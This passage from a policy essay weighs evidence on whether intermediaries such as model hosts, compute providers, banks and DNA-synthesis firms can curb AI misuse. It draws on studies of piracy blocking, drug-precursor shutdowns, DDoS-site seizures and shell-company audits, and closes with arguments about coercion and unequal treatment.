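The notice did not name the provider or explain why it had withdrawn. Within days, journalists investigating the site publicly named a man they believed to be one of its main operators, so fear of exposure may also have discouraged a relaunch. The closure shows that losing a supplier can end a large site, but only if the operators cannot or do not want to rebuild it.

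Nobody seems to have measured where the site's users went. The two 4chan studies began after it closed, and they can't separate the effect of the closure from that of Civitai's ban less than three weeks later. Someone who only wanted to watch existing videos could find them on other pornography sites, but the forum's accumulated advice and trusted sellers were presumably harder to replace.

Many smaller sites depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 websites that undress people in photographs. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Indicator estimated that the sites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year.

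These figures show how many sites a few companies could inconvenience, but not for how long. A site can replace Google's sign-in button with its own form in a day, and many firms sell hosting. Moving is more disruptive when several suppliers refuse at the same time, especially if one of them handles payments.

The customers of these sites may be easier to deter than the people on 4chan, because someone who pays to upload a photograph and click a button has probably not learned to run a model at home. But these customers can switch to another of the 85 sites in a minute, so closing the sites one by one would achieve very little.

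### Piracy, drugs and cyberattacks

Studies in three older fields have the before-and-after measurements that the AI cases lack.

| Intervention | Largest measured effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one piracy site in the UK, 2012 | No increase in legal viewing | Does not apply |
| Blocking 19 piracy sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 | 7–12% more use of legal subscription services | At least the few months studied |
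| Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in the US, 1995 | 50% fewer hospital admissions linked to the drug | Mostly gone within 18 months |
| Seizing DDoS-for-hire sites, December 2022 | 20–40% fewer attacks | About six weeks |
| Seizing DDoS-for-hire sites again, May 2023 | Very little | Does not apply |

In the British piracy cases, courts ordered internet providers to block particular websites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used individuals' browsing records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so, since a block should mainly change the behaviour of the first group. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for everybody, such as a popular new series on Netflix.

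When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users visited other piracy sites more often or used a VPN to get around the block, rather than turning to legal services. When the providers blocked many sites at once, piracy fell and the use of legal subscriptions rose. Users could still have found an unblocked site, but subscribing to a service like Netflix may have seemed easier.

The result supports coordinated action by several intermediaries, but it may not apply to all AI users, because film pirates had a legal way to get almost what they wanted. Some users of uncensored language models do too, since an ordinary model will answer most of their questions. A person who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute, so they might be more likely than a film pirate to keep searching when blocked.

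In May 1995 the US government shut down two companies thought to supply more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared prices, purity, hospital records, treatment records and arrests before and after the shutdown. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

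The drug's price returned to normal within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests approached their old levels within 18 months, presumably because manufacturers had found other sources of the chemicals. The people who used the drug did not have to find a new method because their suppliers did. Similarly, if a compute provider turns away the company behind an undressing app, the company could find another provider, and its customers would then notice no difference.

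Like undressing apps, DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters, let people without technical skill do harm for a small fee. A customer enters the address of a website or a rival gamer, and the service floods it with traffic until it stops working. Police in several countries seized about 50 of the services' web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) combined records of millions of attacks with data on visits to the sites and conversations among their users in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

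More than half of the services seized in the first wave came back under a new address, typically within a day. The new sites looked much like the old ones but had 80–90% fewer visitors. Models banned by Civitai also survived elsewhere but were used less. Yet the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so customers must have found other services, or the few who returned must have been enough to sustain the attacks. An AI host that measures its success by low traffic to re-uploaded models could likewise overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

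The second wave had hardly any effect on attacks, and all of the services it targeted returned, typically within two days. Operators may have learned to keep a spare address ready. Together, though, the seizures made users more worried about getting caught and led some operators to leave the business.

An earlier study, *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), found a longer effect from a smaller operation. Attacks fell for about ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 of these sites in December 2018. The study also examined search advertisements that Britain's National Crime Agency bought to warn young people that such attacks are illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks in other countries kept rising. Such a warning doesn't remove a site that a competitor could replace, and Google can show it without refusing anyone service.

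### Complete, partial and slow displacement

Nearly all refused users go elsewhere when only one of many suppliers refuses and the others are just as easy to find. The blocking of The Pirate Bay is the clearest example, and deleting a single copy of an uncensored model probably has the same result. Fewer users go elsewhere when most of the convenient suppliers refuse at about the same time. Some users then settle for something lawful or decide that the search is not worth it, as happened when British courts ordered dozens of piracy sites blocked.

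Displacement can also be slow, and then it matters how much harm the delay prevents. If hospital admissions for methamphetamine fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the intervention prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. A six-week fall of 20–40% in DDoS attacks prevented between one and two and a half weeks' worth. In the simple model of prevention, the share of refused users who find a substitute therefore starts low and rises over time. A government that wants a lasting reduction has to act again before that share has risen far, and the second wave of DDoS seizures shows that repeating the same measure may not be enough.

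How quickly a wrongdoer recovers seems to depend on what they have to replace. Replacing a web address takes a day, but drug manufacturers took months to replace a supply of controlled chemicals because they had to find a seller with enough stock who was willing to take the risk. In AI, a model file is more like the web address, and a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is more like the chemicals. A developer that loses access to such a cluster may need months to find another, particularly if the remaining providers ask the same questions.

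If the comparison holds, refusals by compute providers will last longer than deletions by model hosts, but only for projects that need a great deal of computing power. Someone who wants to run an image editor needs only a single chip, which they can rent almost anywhere. No study has followed AI developers after a compute provider refused them, so this prediction is untested.

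## Do intermediaries carry out the checks they are given?

Displacement only matters if firms refuse the customers they should refuse. Researchers can test this directly by posing as such customers. Political scientists have tested banks and agents who set up companies this way, and biologists have tested firms that make DNA to order. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of compute providers, so most of the evidence comes from these other fields.

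### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property. If nobody knows who controls it, the police can trace stolen money to the company but no further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, therefore expects countries to make sure the authorities can find the real owner. In practice this depends on the agents who form companies for a fee, because they can ask customers for identity documents.

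For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies ask customers for identification. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Every email asked for help setting up a company with some confidentiality, and asked which documents the agent needed. The researchers varied the other details at random. In the harmless version, the email came from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the rules, mentioned penalties or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

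The table gives the results for the international sample, which included few American firms, as percentages of the emails sent.

| Email | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
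| Extra payment | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |

Agents refused the apparent terrorist about as often as the harmless Dane. Some may have screened him out by not answering, since agents ignored his emails 13 percentage points more often. But most failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. In the international sample, 91% of the agents who had ignored the researchers also ignored a bland follow-up.

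Findley and colleagues find it alarming that the corruption email led to fewer demands for certified documents than the harmless one. Most of that difference arises because fewer agents replied to the corruption email. Among agents who replied, 34% demanded certified documents from the harmless customer, 33% from the corruption risk and 37% from the terrorism risk. The agents who replied to different emails may not be comparable, but these figures suggest that they asked everyone for much the same documents, even though international rules call for closer checks on risky customers.

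The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach about 12 agents in the international sample, on average, before one offered a company without asking for any identification. More than nine in ten approaches therefore failed, but a criminal could still get an anonymous company by spending an afternoon writing emails.

Findley and colleagues estimate that a customer would have to approach about 25 company-formation agents in tax havens, on average, before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 8 in rich countries. In a separate American sample, only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. The United States did not regulate these agents, so many of the firms were ignoring an international standard rather than a domestic law. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no agent in the study offered a company without identification. Several countries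 that regulate the agents had near-perfect records, and this is the study's best evidence that firms will do the checks if somebody supervises them.

Stricter laws alone seem to have achieved less. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement after a decade of new rules on company ownership.

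One of those reforms was the public register of owners. Britain did not verify what people declared for its register, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". The 2026 US rule on remote access to chips also relies on what customers declare.

### The same test on banks

Banks are larger than company-formation agents, and governments supervise them much more closely. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they registered some of the companies in New Zealand and Australia, and others in places that should have worried a bank, such as Papua New Guinea for corruption and Pakistan for terrorism.

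*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft, reports that about 5,000 banks received 15,563 emails and answered 22.7% of them. Banks were noticeably more likely to refuse when an email signalled a link to Pakistan or said that the owner would not reveal his identity. Most other signals made little difference. The 116 scholars whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected much larger effects.

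Some emails said the company had a turnover of $500,000 and others said $30 million, but banks treated them alike. If banks were knowingly accepting risk for profit, they should have been keener on the richer customer. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank staff instead send almost everyone a standard reply. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, similarly complained in 2019 that the checks too often become "a tick-box process".

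The experiment shows what banks said they would require, and a bank might still look more closely before it opened an account. But ICIJ reports that even among the replies that requested documents, about a third did not specify that the documents had to identify the company's real owner, so a hired representative could have sent his own passport.

A compute provider that serves thousands of small customers would probably write a script too. Scripts work well for simple tests, such as whether a customer has supplied a passport, but badly for judging what a customer intends to do with the compute. For the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips, the provider negotiates each contract individually and somebody senior has to approve it. This allows more judgement, but the size of the contract could also influence that judgement.

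### DNA firms that shipped a dangerous virus in parts

Many DNA-synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order, voluntarily compare orders with lists of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate about a test his team ran with the FBI's approval. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 firms. Thirty-six of them shipped the fragments, although the buyer used a pseudonym and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments.

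Membership in the industry's voluntary screening group made little difference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 12 of the 13 group members tested also shipped the order. Only one company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

These firms broke no law, and Esvelt said the industry had asked Congress to regulate it. The firms did not want to supply unauthorised buyers, but nobody told them which researchers and projects were legitimate. A compute provider that has to judge the purpose of a customer's biology model lacks similar information, and better motives or larger penalties would not help either kind of firm decide.

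The US government was slow to respond. In April 2024 a White House framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 a new administration ordered its agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The order gave them 90 days. More than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether they had finished, according to Legis1 (2026).

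The replacement came on 5 November 2026, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report on it in *Science*. The policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen their orders. It takes effect in stages over 340 days. Biosecurity experts welcomed it but pointed out that it does not cover privately funded buyers or machines already in use. It also relies on the standards agency NIST to do a lot of work without guaranteed funding.

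NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to buyers who aren't federal grantees. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which has been before the Senate since January, would do this by requiring every firm that sells to American customers to screen. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests to check whether firms comply.

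Foreign suppliers are a harder problem. China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that one lax supplier can undermine everyone else's screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful and thinks foreign firms may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

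### What do money-laundering checks cost and stop?

Banks have checked customers for decades, so their experience should show whether such checks are worth the money. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 article by Ronald Pol in *Policy Design and Practice*. He estimated that authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals earn each year, or 0.1%, while compliance costs about $300 billion, or $100 for every $1 recovered.

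Other estimates of the share recovered are also low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscate 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

All of these percentages divide a fairly well-known number by a guess at the total amount of criminal money, since criminals do not report their income. Peter Reuter, an economist who has studied drug markets for decades, has questioned whether estimates of that total are either feasible or useful. Pol's cost figure is uncertain too, because it is extrapolated from surveys of financial firms. The US Government Accountability Office studied eleven American banks and found that compliance accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than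 1% at each of the three largest.

A more basic objection is that recovered money is a poor measure of success, because preventing a crime leaves no proceeds to recover. The low recovery rate is strong evidence that the system takes little from criminals, but weak evidence about how much crime it deters. The same American study surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and found that most had used banks' reports in their investigations, including those into fraud and drug trafficking. If Pol's totals are roughly right, and assuming that a dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the checks would have to prevent about a tenth of criminal income to match their cost, and nobody knows whether they do.

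The estimates for DNA screening look better. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Their report argues for mandatory screening, and any such figure depends on guesses about rare disasters. Still, a DNA firm can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, while a bank sees only a payment. A compute provider that checks a few hundred very large customers would have lower costs than a bank, but it would learn little more than a bank does about what its customers intend.

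### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

The closest thing to an audit of identity checks in AI is the UK AI Security Institute's work on whether models can open accounts and rent machines. Those tests show how easily an AI agent might pass a check, but not how many providers carry out checks or whether they examine suspicious customers more closely.

Researchers could adapt the bank experiment fairly easily. They could register companies in several countries, ask providers for 1,000 H100s, and vary the owner's nationality and the stated purpose at random. The small number of providers would limit what they could learn. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment with 20 providers in each group could detect a large difference, such as refusal rates of 20% and 60%. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% would require more than 400 providers in each group.

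For now, the best evidence is what companies disclose about their own services. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said they wanted Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that ran many accounts at once, with more than 20,000 in one network.

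This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. The accounts had passed Anthropic's sign-up checks, and the company found the campaigns later by looking for patterns across accounts. It then tightened the checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types it said fraudsters exploited most.

The figures count only the fraud that Anthropic detected, and Anthropic has an interest in publicising the conduct of laboratories it competes with. They still show that a determined customer can obtain thousands of accounts from a developer that wants to keep it out. A cloud company with less at stake would probably be worse at checking small accounts, but it should be better at checking large ones, because nobody can rent 30,000 linked chips through thousands of student accounts.

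People who use stolen accounts avoid the identity check. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group it called Storm-2139, which had collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed online. The group used them to reach image generators on Microsoft's cloud, got around the safeguards and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The accounts belonged to genuine customers, so even a perfect check at sign-up would not have stopped the group.

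### Checking a customer you own or depend on

An intermediary can also fail to carry out checks because it prefers not to know what they would reveal. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) found that American banks that gained more from shale-gas booms sent the government fewer reports of suspicious activity, even though the booms took place in unrelated states. The number of reports therefore depended partly on a bank's commercial situation and not only on how suspicious its customers were. The results also suggest that criminals and lax banks tend to do business with each other.

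This seems to conflict with the experiment in which banks ignored a customer's wealth, but both can be true if staff follow a script and managers decide how much to spend on writing and enforcing it. Checks can then fail without any clerk taking a bribe. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024, prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored over about six years, while managers tried to keep the compliance budget flat.

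In AI, the conflict of interest is often easy to see from who owns what.

| Relationship | Example | Why the provider might not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and developer are the same firm | xAI built its Colossus data centres in Memphis to train its own models | It would be stopping its own product |
| Provider part-owns the developer | Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025 | Refusal would reduce the value of its stake |
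| Provider depends on one customer | Microsoft accounted for 62% of the cloud company CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 | Refusal could ruin it |

Many of the largest AI data centres fit one of these descriptions. Google and Meta train their models in their own facilities. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, built a very large site in Indiana for Anthropic. OpenAI uses the data centre in Abilene, Texas, through Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, when Oracle's order book totalled $455 billion.

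A Federal Trade Commission staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted and, in some cases, a degree of control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. An investor with such rights may learn much more about a training run than an ordinary provider could infer from power use, but it would be less willing than most firms to report what it learned.

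This is a serious problem for Heim and colleagues' scheme, which is aimed at these customers. So few companies supply the computing power for frontier models that they can be supervised, but this concentration also ties them to the laboratories they are supposed to check. A cloud company has good reason to refuse an unknown shell company that wants 30,000 chips, but very little reason to refuse a laboratory it partly owns. The scheme might therefore work best against newcomers, even though the established laboratories train the most capable models. Requiring providers to report automatically would help, because it leaves them less discretion than requiring them to make their own judgments.

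NVIDIA's interests differ from a cloud company's because it earns money when a data centre buys chips, whoever rents them later. Its reported limit of November 2026 still let Chinese customers take almost half of a data centre's business and apparently went little further than NVIDIA thought the law required. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that loses sales by setting stricter limits. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after the government asked for its records.

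NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face would give it a similar interest in models. People need chips to run the models they download, so a popular model helps to sell hardware even if somebody has removed its safeguards. Hugging Face's uneven enforcement began long before the deal, so NVIDIA did not cause it. NVIDIA could improve enforcement, because a company that needs export licences has more to lose by angering a government than an independent website does. But NVIDIA's promise to let users upload and download the models they choose might weaken enforcement.

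### What Microsoft found when it looked

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew service from an important customer. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was reportedly stored in the Netherlands.

Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August article, it started a second review with an outside law firm.

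On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that the company had disabled certain services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and had not read the customer's data. These records included information on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, including the amount, and of AI services.

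So Microsoft had useful evidence without opening any customer files. It had held at least some of it for a while, but acted on it only after journalists told it what to look for. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had drawn on sources that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Employees had also been protesting against the contracts for more than a year.

The case supports keeping detailed records, because an investigator with a specific question may be able to answer it from bills and emails. It is much weaker evidence that a provider will notice misuse unprompted. Microsoft's refusal was also narrow and late. The company continued to serve other parts of the ministry, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the August article, well before Microsoft disabled anything.

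### Which remedies would help?

Audits are the usual response to poor compliance. Auditors can establish whether a provider has ownership documents for each large customer and whether its records match its electricity bills. They are good at finding skipped checks. Findley and colleagues note in their draft on banks that when Britain's financial regulator examined banks in 2011, more than half had failed to make the required extra checks on risky customers. Some of those banks explained that the customers were "very nice". But an auditor who only counts completed forms will reward the tick-box approach that Lewis complained about.

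A test purchase measures how an intermediary responds to a suspicious customer. It also takes little time. Findley and colleagues estimated that each email took an agent three to five minutes. DNA firms have begun to face more systematic tests. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project, planned for 2024 and 2025, to test suppliers using customers and orders of varying risk. For AI, the method suits rentals of a few hundred chips, which a start-up might plausibly want. It would not work for a frontier training run, because an unknown company that asks for 30,000 chips arouses suspicion whatever documents it provides, and providers already know the customers who matter at that scale well.

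Penalties deter a firm only if it fears whoever imposes them. In *Global Shell Games*, mentioning FATF's penalties had no significant effect on how many agents offered a company without identification. In the American sample, mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure cut the share of agents offering one from 11.1% to 7.6%. The penalty also has to be large enough to make up for a low chance of detection. If a provider would make $42 million in profit from a training run it should refuse, and has a 5% chance of getting caught, refusal is the better choice only if the fine is above $840 million. BIS's threat to cut off new chips may be more persuasive than a fine.

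Large penalties encourage overblocking. A safe harbour can limit this by protecting firms that did their checks properly, but it should require more than a complete file, or firms will focus on the paperwork. A regulator could protect providers that pass regular test purchases and report what they find. Providers would then have a reason to look for bad customers, since finding one would no longer count against them.

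In Esvelt's test, each DNA firm saw only its own order. Firms can deal with customers who shop around by sharing lists of those they have refused. US law already protects banks that share information about suspected money laundering, and Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts other payment firms have closed.

The shell-company results give a rough idea of what such a list could achieve. Suppose the customer with the terrorism profile approaches agents one at a time, and any agent who refuses him adds him to a list that all the others check. Agents refused him 10.1% of the time and offered him an anonymous company 5.4% of the time, so in about 65% of cases an agent would refuse him before any agent offered him a company. He could start again under another name, unless the list recorded the owner's verified identity.

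Agents refused the harmless customer 11.1% of the time, slightly more often than the apparent terrorist, for reasons such as being too busy. A list of everyone they refused would therefore have been at least as likely to include honest customers as apparent terrorists. To be useful, a list would have to record only refusals for a stated and checkable reason, such as a forged passport or a false declaration of ownership.

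## Are individual users coerced less?

If compute providers shared a list of customers they had refused, an honest customer could be shut out of every provider at once without being accused of a crime. Some philosophers would not call this coercion, because nobody threatened the customer.

### Threats, closed doors and identity checks

Most recent writing on coercion follows Robert Nozick, who in 1969 analysed it as a threat that works. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists his conditions, which are roughly that one person threatens to make another worse off for doing something, and the other believes the threat and holds back at least partly because of it. A law that threatens prison for making fake nudes coerces a teenager who wanted to make one but holds back because he is afraid of prison. Deleting the model he would have used does not coerce him in this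 sense.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, points out that accounts like Nozick's do not count handcuffing or imprisoning someone as coercion, because a person in handcuffs isn't choosing under a threat. An older tradition, which Anderson defends, treats these as the clearest cases. In that tradition, a powerful agent coerces someone when it uses its power to constrain what they can do, either by disabling them or by threatening to. Anderson mainly means the power to use force, such as that of the police. A website uses no force when it deletes a file, but a government that threatens to punish the website relies on its power to use force, and the teenager loses an option as a result.

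Providers can also make surveillance a condition of service, for example by renting chips only to people who show a passport. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline we compare it with. It is a threat if people could previously rent chips anonymously, because the demand makes them worse off, but an offer if the provider owes nobody its service. The distinction matters less once the law makes every provider demand a passport, because a customer who objects can't rent from another provider instead.

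Duties on intermediaries involve almost no threats against users, but they can take away users' options and require surveillance of them. Both have to count as coercion, even if they are usually milder than a threat of prison.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig explained how removing options can control people. He argued that law, social norms, prices and architecture all regulate behaviour. By architecture he meant the way the physical or digital world is built. A fine for speeding affects drivers who know about it and fear it, while a speed bump slows every driver. Architecture also gives people no rule to disobey, so someone who can't find a model never gets a defendant's chance to tell a court that the law is unjust or doesn't apply. Lessig worried that governments could use this kind of indirect control to hide their own responsibility.

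*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) describes how officials who could not easily reach speakers or listeners on the internet pressured the companies that connected them. The companies then paid most of the cost of monitoring. This does not threaten individual users, but a company that fears a penalty may block far more than the government wanted.

### The best case for intermediary duties

Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, officials would supervise a few providers, which would check a few hundred customers at most, nearly all of them companies. Nobody would search a home or a phone, and most people would never notice the scheme. Similarly, when a model host deletes a LoRA of a politician, this affects only the people who wanted it.

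A user who is refused service also loses less than one who is convicted. They don't get a criminal record or a fine, and they can often get what they need from another supplier. When there are few other suppliers, a refusal is more effective but also more coercive.

The main alternative is to pursue users, as the American record industry did on a large scale. In September 2003 it sued 261 people for sharing songs online. Within five years it had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the lawsuits (EFF, 2008). *RIAA to stop suing 'pirates'* (Collier, 2008) puts the number at about 35,000 by the time the industry decided to stop suing most file-sharers.

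Most of the people the Recording Industry Association of America pursued for file sharing settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, since hiring a lawyer usually cost more. One of the first was a twelve-year-old girl living in public housing, whose case ended with a public apology and a payment of $2,000. In the first case to reach trial, the jury ordered Jammie Thomas, a single mother, to pay $222,000 for 24 songs. The judge threw out the verdict in 2008, but after two more trials an appeals court restored the $222,000 award in 2012.

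Some of the accusations were plainly wrong. The industry accused a grandmother of using a program that did not run on her type of computer, and sued a woman who had died months earlier. EFF chose striking cases and gives no overall error rate. Nobody can know the true rate, because innocent people had the same financial reason to settle as guilty ones.

The lawsuits were severe for the people sued, but the risk of being sued was small. Tens of millions of Americans shared files. If 20 million did, 30,000 cases over five years would mean that about one person in 670 faced a claim. At $4,000 per case, the average expected cost was $6 per person, so it is unsurprising that file-sharing kept growing.

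A well-run system for prosecuting people over fake nudes would probably be less coercive than the record-industry lawsuits were. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can't send thousands of letters demanding money. The harm to the victim is also much more serious than the loss of a song sale.

France chose a gentler approach. A 2009 law created an agency, HADOPI, which emailed a warning when rights holders caught someone's internet connection sharing copyrighted works. It sent a second warning if this happened again, and could refer a third offence to a prosecutor. Parliament had wanted to let the agency itself disconnect people, but the Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do so, because internet access had become so important to free expression.

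By mid-2013 HADOPI had sent almost two million first warnings. Courts had ordered only one disconnection, for 15 days, and it was apparently never carried out. The government abolished the penalty that July. A court fined the first person convicted €150 for failing to secure his connection, although his wife said she had downloaded the songs. By 2020 the fines had brought in about €87,000, while the agency had cost taxpayers about €82 million.

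HADOPI punished very few people but identified a great many, so a rule aimed at users can also involve mass surveillance. Both campaigns also depended on intermediaries, because only internet providers could match an IP address to a name. In the United States, the record industry issued more than 3,000 demands for names before an appeals court ruled in December 2003 that it had to file a lawsuit first. Those demands had required no evidence of infringement and no judge's approval. Prosecuting users of AI systems would probably also begin with a demand for a company's customer records. Unlike a general identity check, that demand would concern particular people whom investigators already suspected.

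### Refused without a reason

The strongest objection to intermediary duties is that they affect lawful users who may never learn why. Pennsylvania once required internet providers to block about 400 web addresses that allegedly contained child pornography. Kreimer cites a court's finding that the providers also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites. In all but one case, the providers complied without waiting for a court to decide whether the material was illegal.

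Kreimer explains that a speaker can edit a page to comply with the law, while an intermediary often finds it easier to cut off the whole site. A small customer is also worth much less to the company than a lawyer's fee. Customers who know this may censor themselves to avoid losing service. The ratio of 3,000 to one is a poor guide to AI, since a model host can delete a single file without affecting others. But for model hosts too, a small customer is worth much less than a lawyer's fee.

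Intermediaries sometimes defend their customers. Verizon, an internet provider, challenged the record industry's demands in court, which led to the 2003 ruling. Verizon had a commercial reason that a free model host lacks, since any of its paying subscribers could have been the next target.

Payment companies can affect lawful users across many sites at once. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop supporting stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest store for PC games, soon prohibited content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It then removed some adult games.

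A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult works from search, including thousands that the campaign had not complained about. It apologised for giving creators no notice and said it had needed to act quickly to keep its payment services. About a week later it began restoring free adult works, but it still needed a payment company that would accept the paid ones.

Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required the stores to restrict anything, and it said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. A creator whose game disappeared could therefore complain to the store, the processor or the card network, and each could blame another company. Civitai faced pressure through similar channels before it banned models of real people, though much of the content there was far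 more harmful.

EFF describes how people who want something removed can move along this chain of companies, trying a company's supplier if the company itself resists. A model host may be willing to defend a controversial file, but it depends on a data centre and a payment processor that have even less interest in the file.

Banks have shown how a duty to check customers can lead them to refuse whole groups. In "de-risking", a bank stops serving a type of customer to avoid the risk instead of assessing each one. In 2013 Barclays gave notice to most of the money-transfer firms it served. One of them, Dahabshiil, handled much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. It won a temporary court order that kept its account open, but few customers can afford to sue a bank. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with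 financial services. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and about 6% had lost an account.

Banks often don't explain their decisions to customers, and sometimes the law forbids them to. An American bank that reports a customer to the government as suspicious is not allowed to tell the customer. This stops criminals from hiding evidence, but it also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake. Requiring compute providers to report suspicious customers could create the same problem if they also had to keep the reports secret.

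### Unequal treatment

A company that can refuse people without explanation can also treat similar cases differently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the host removed models that made the Chinese president sing but kept models that did essentially the same with President Biden. A co-founder of Hugging Face cited the voice software's ban on political uses and the company's own ban on impersonation without consent. Both bans seem to apply to the Biden models too.

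404 Media published its findings weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. The timing raises the suspicion that the company wanted to please the Chinese government, but doesn't prove it. Hugging Face mostly acts on complaints, so it could have taken down the Xi models and left the Biden ones up because somebody had complained only about the Xi models. Even if that is what happened, people who know how to complain have more influence over which models stay up.

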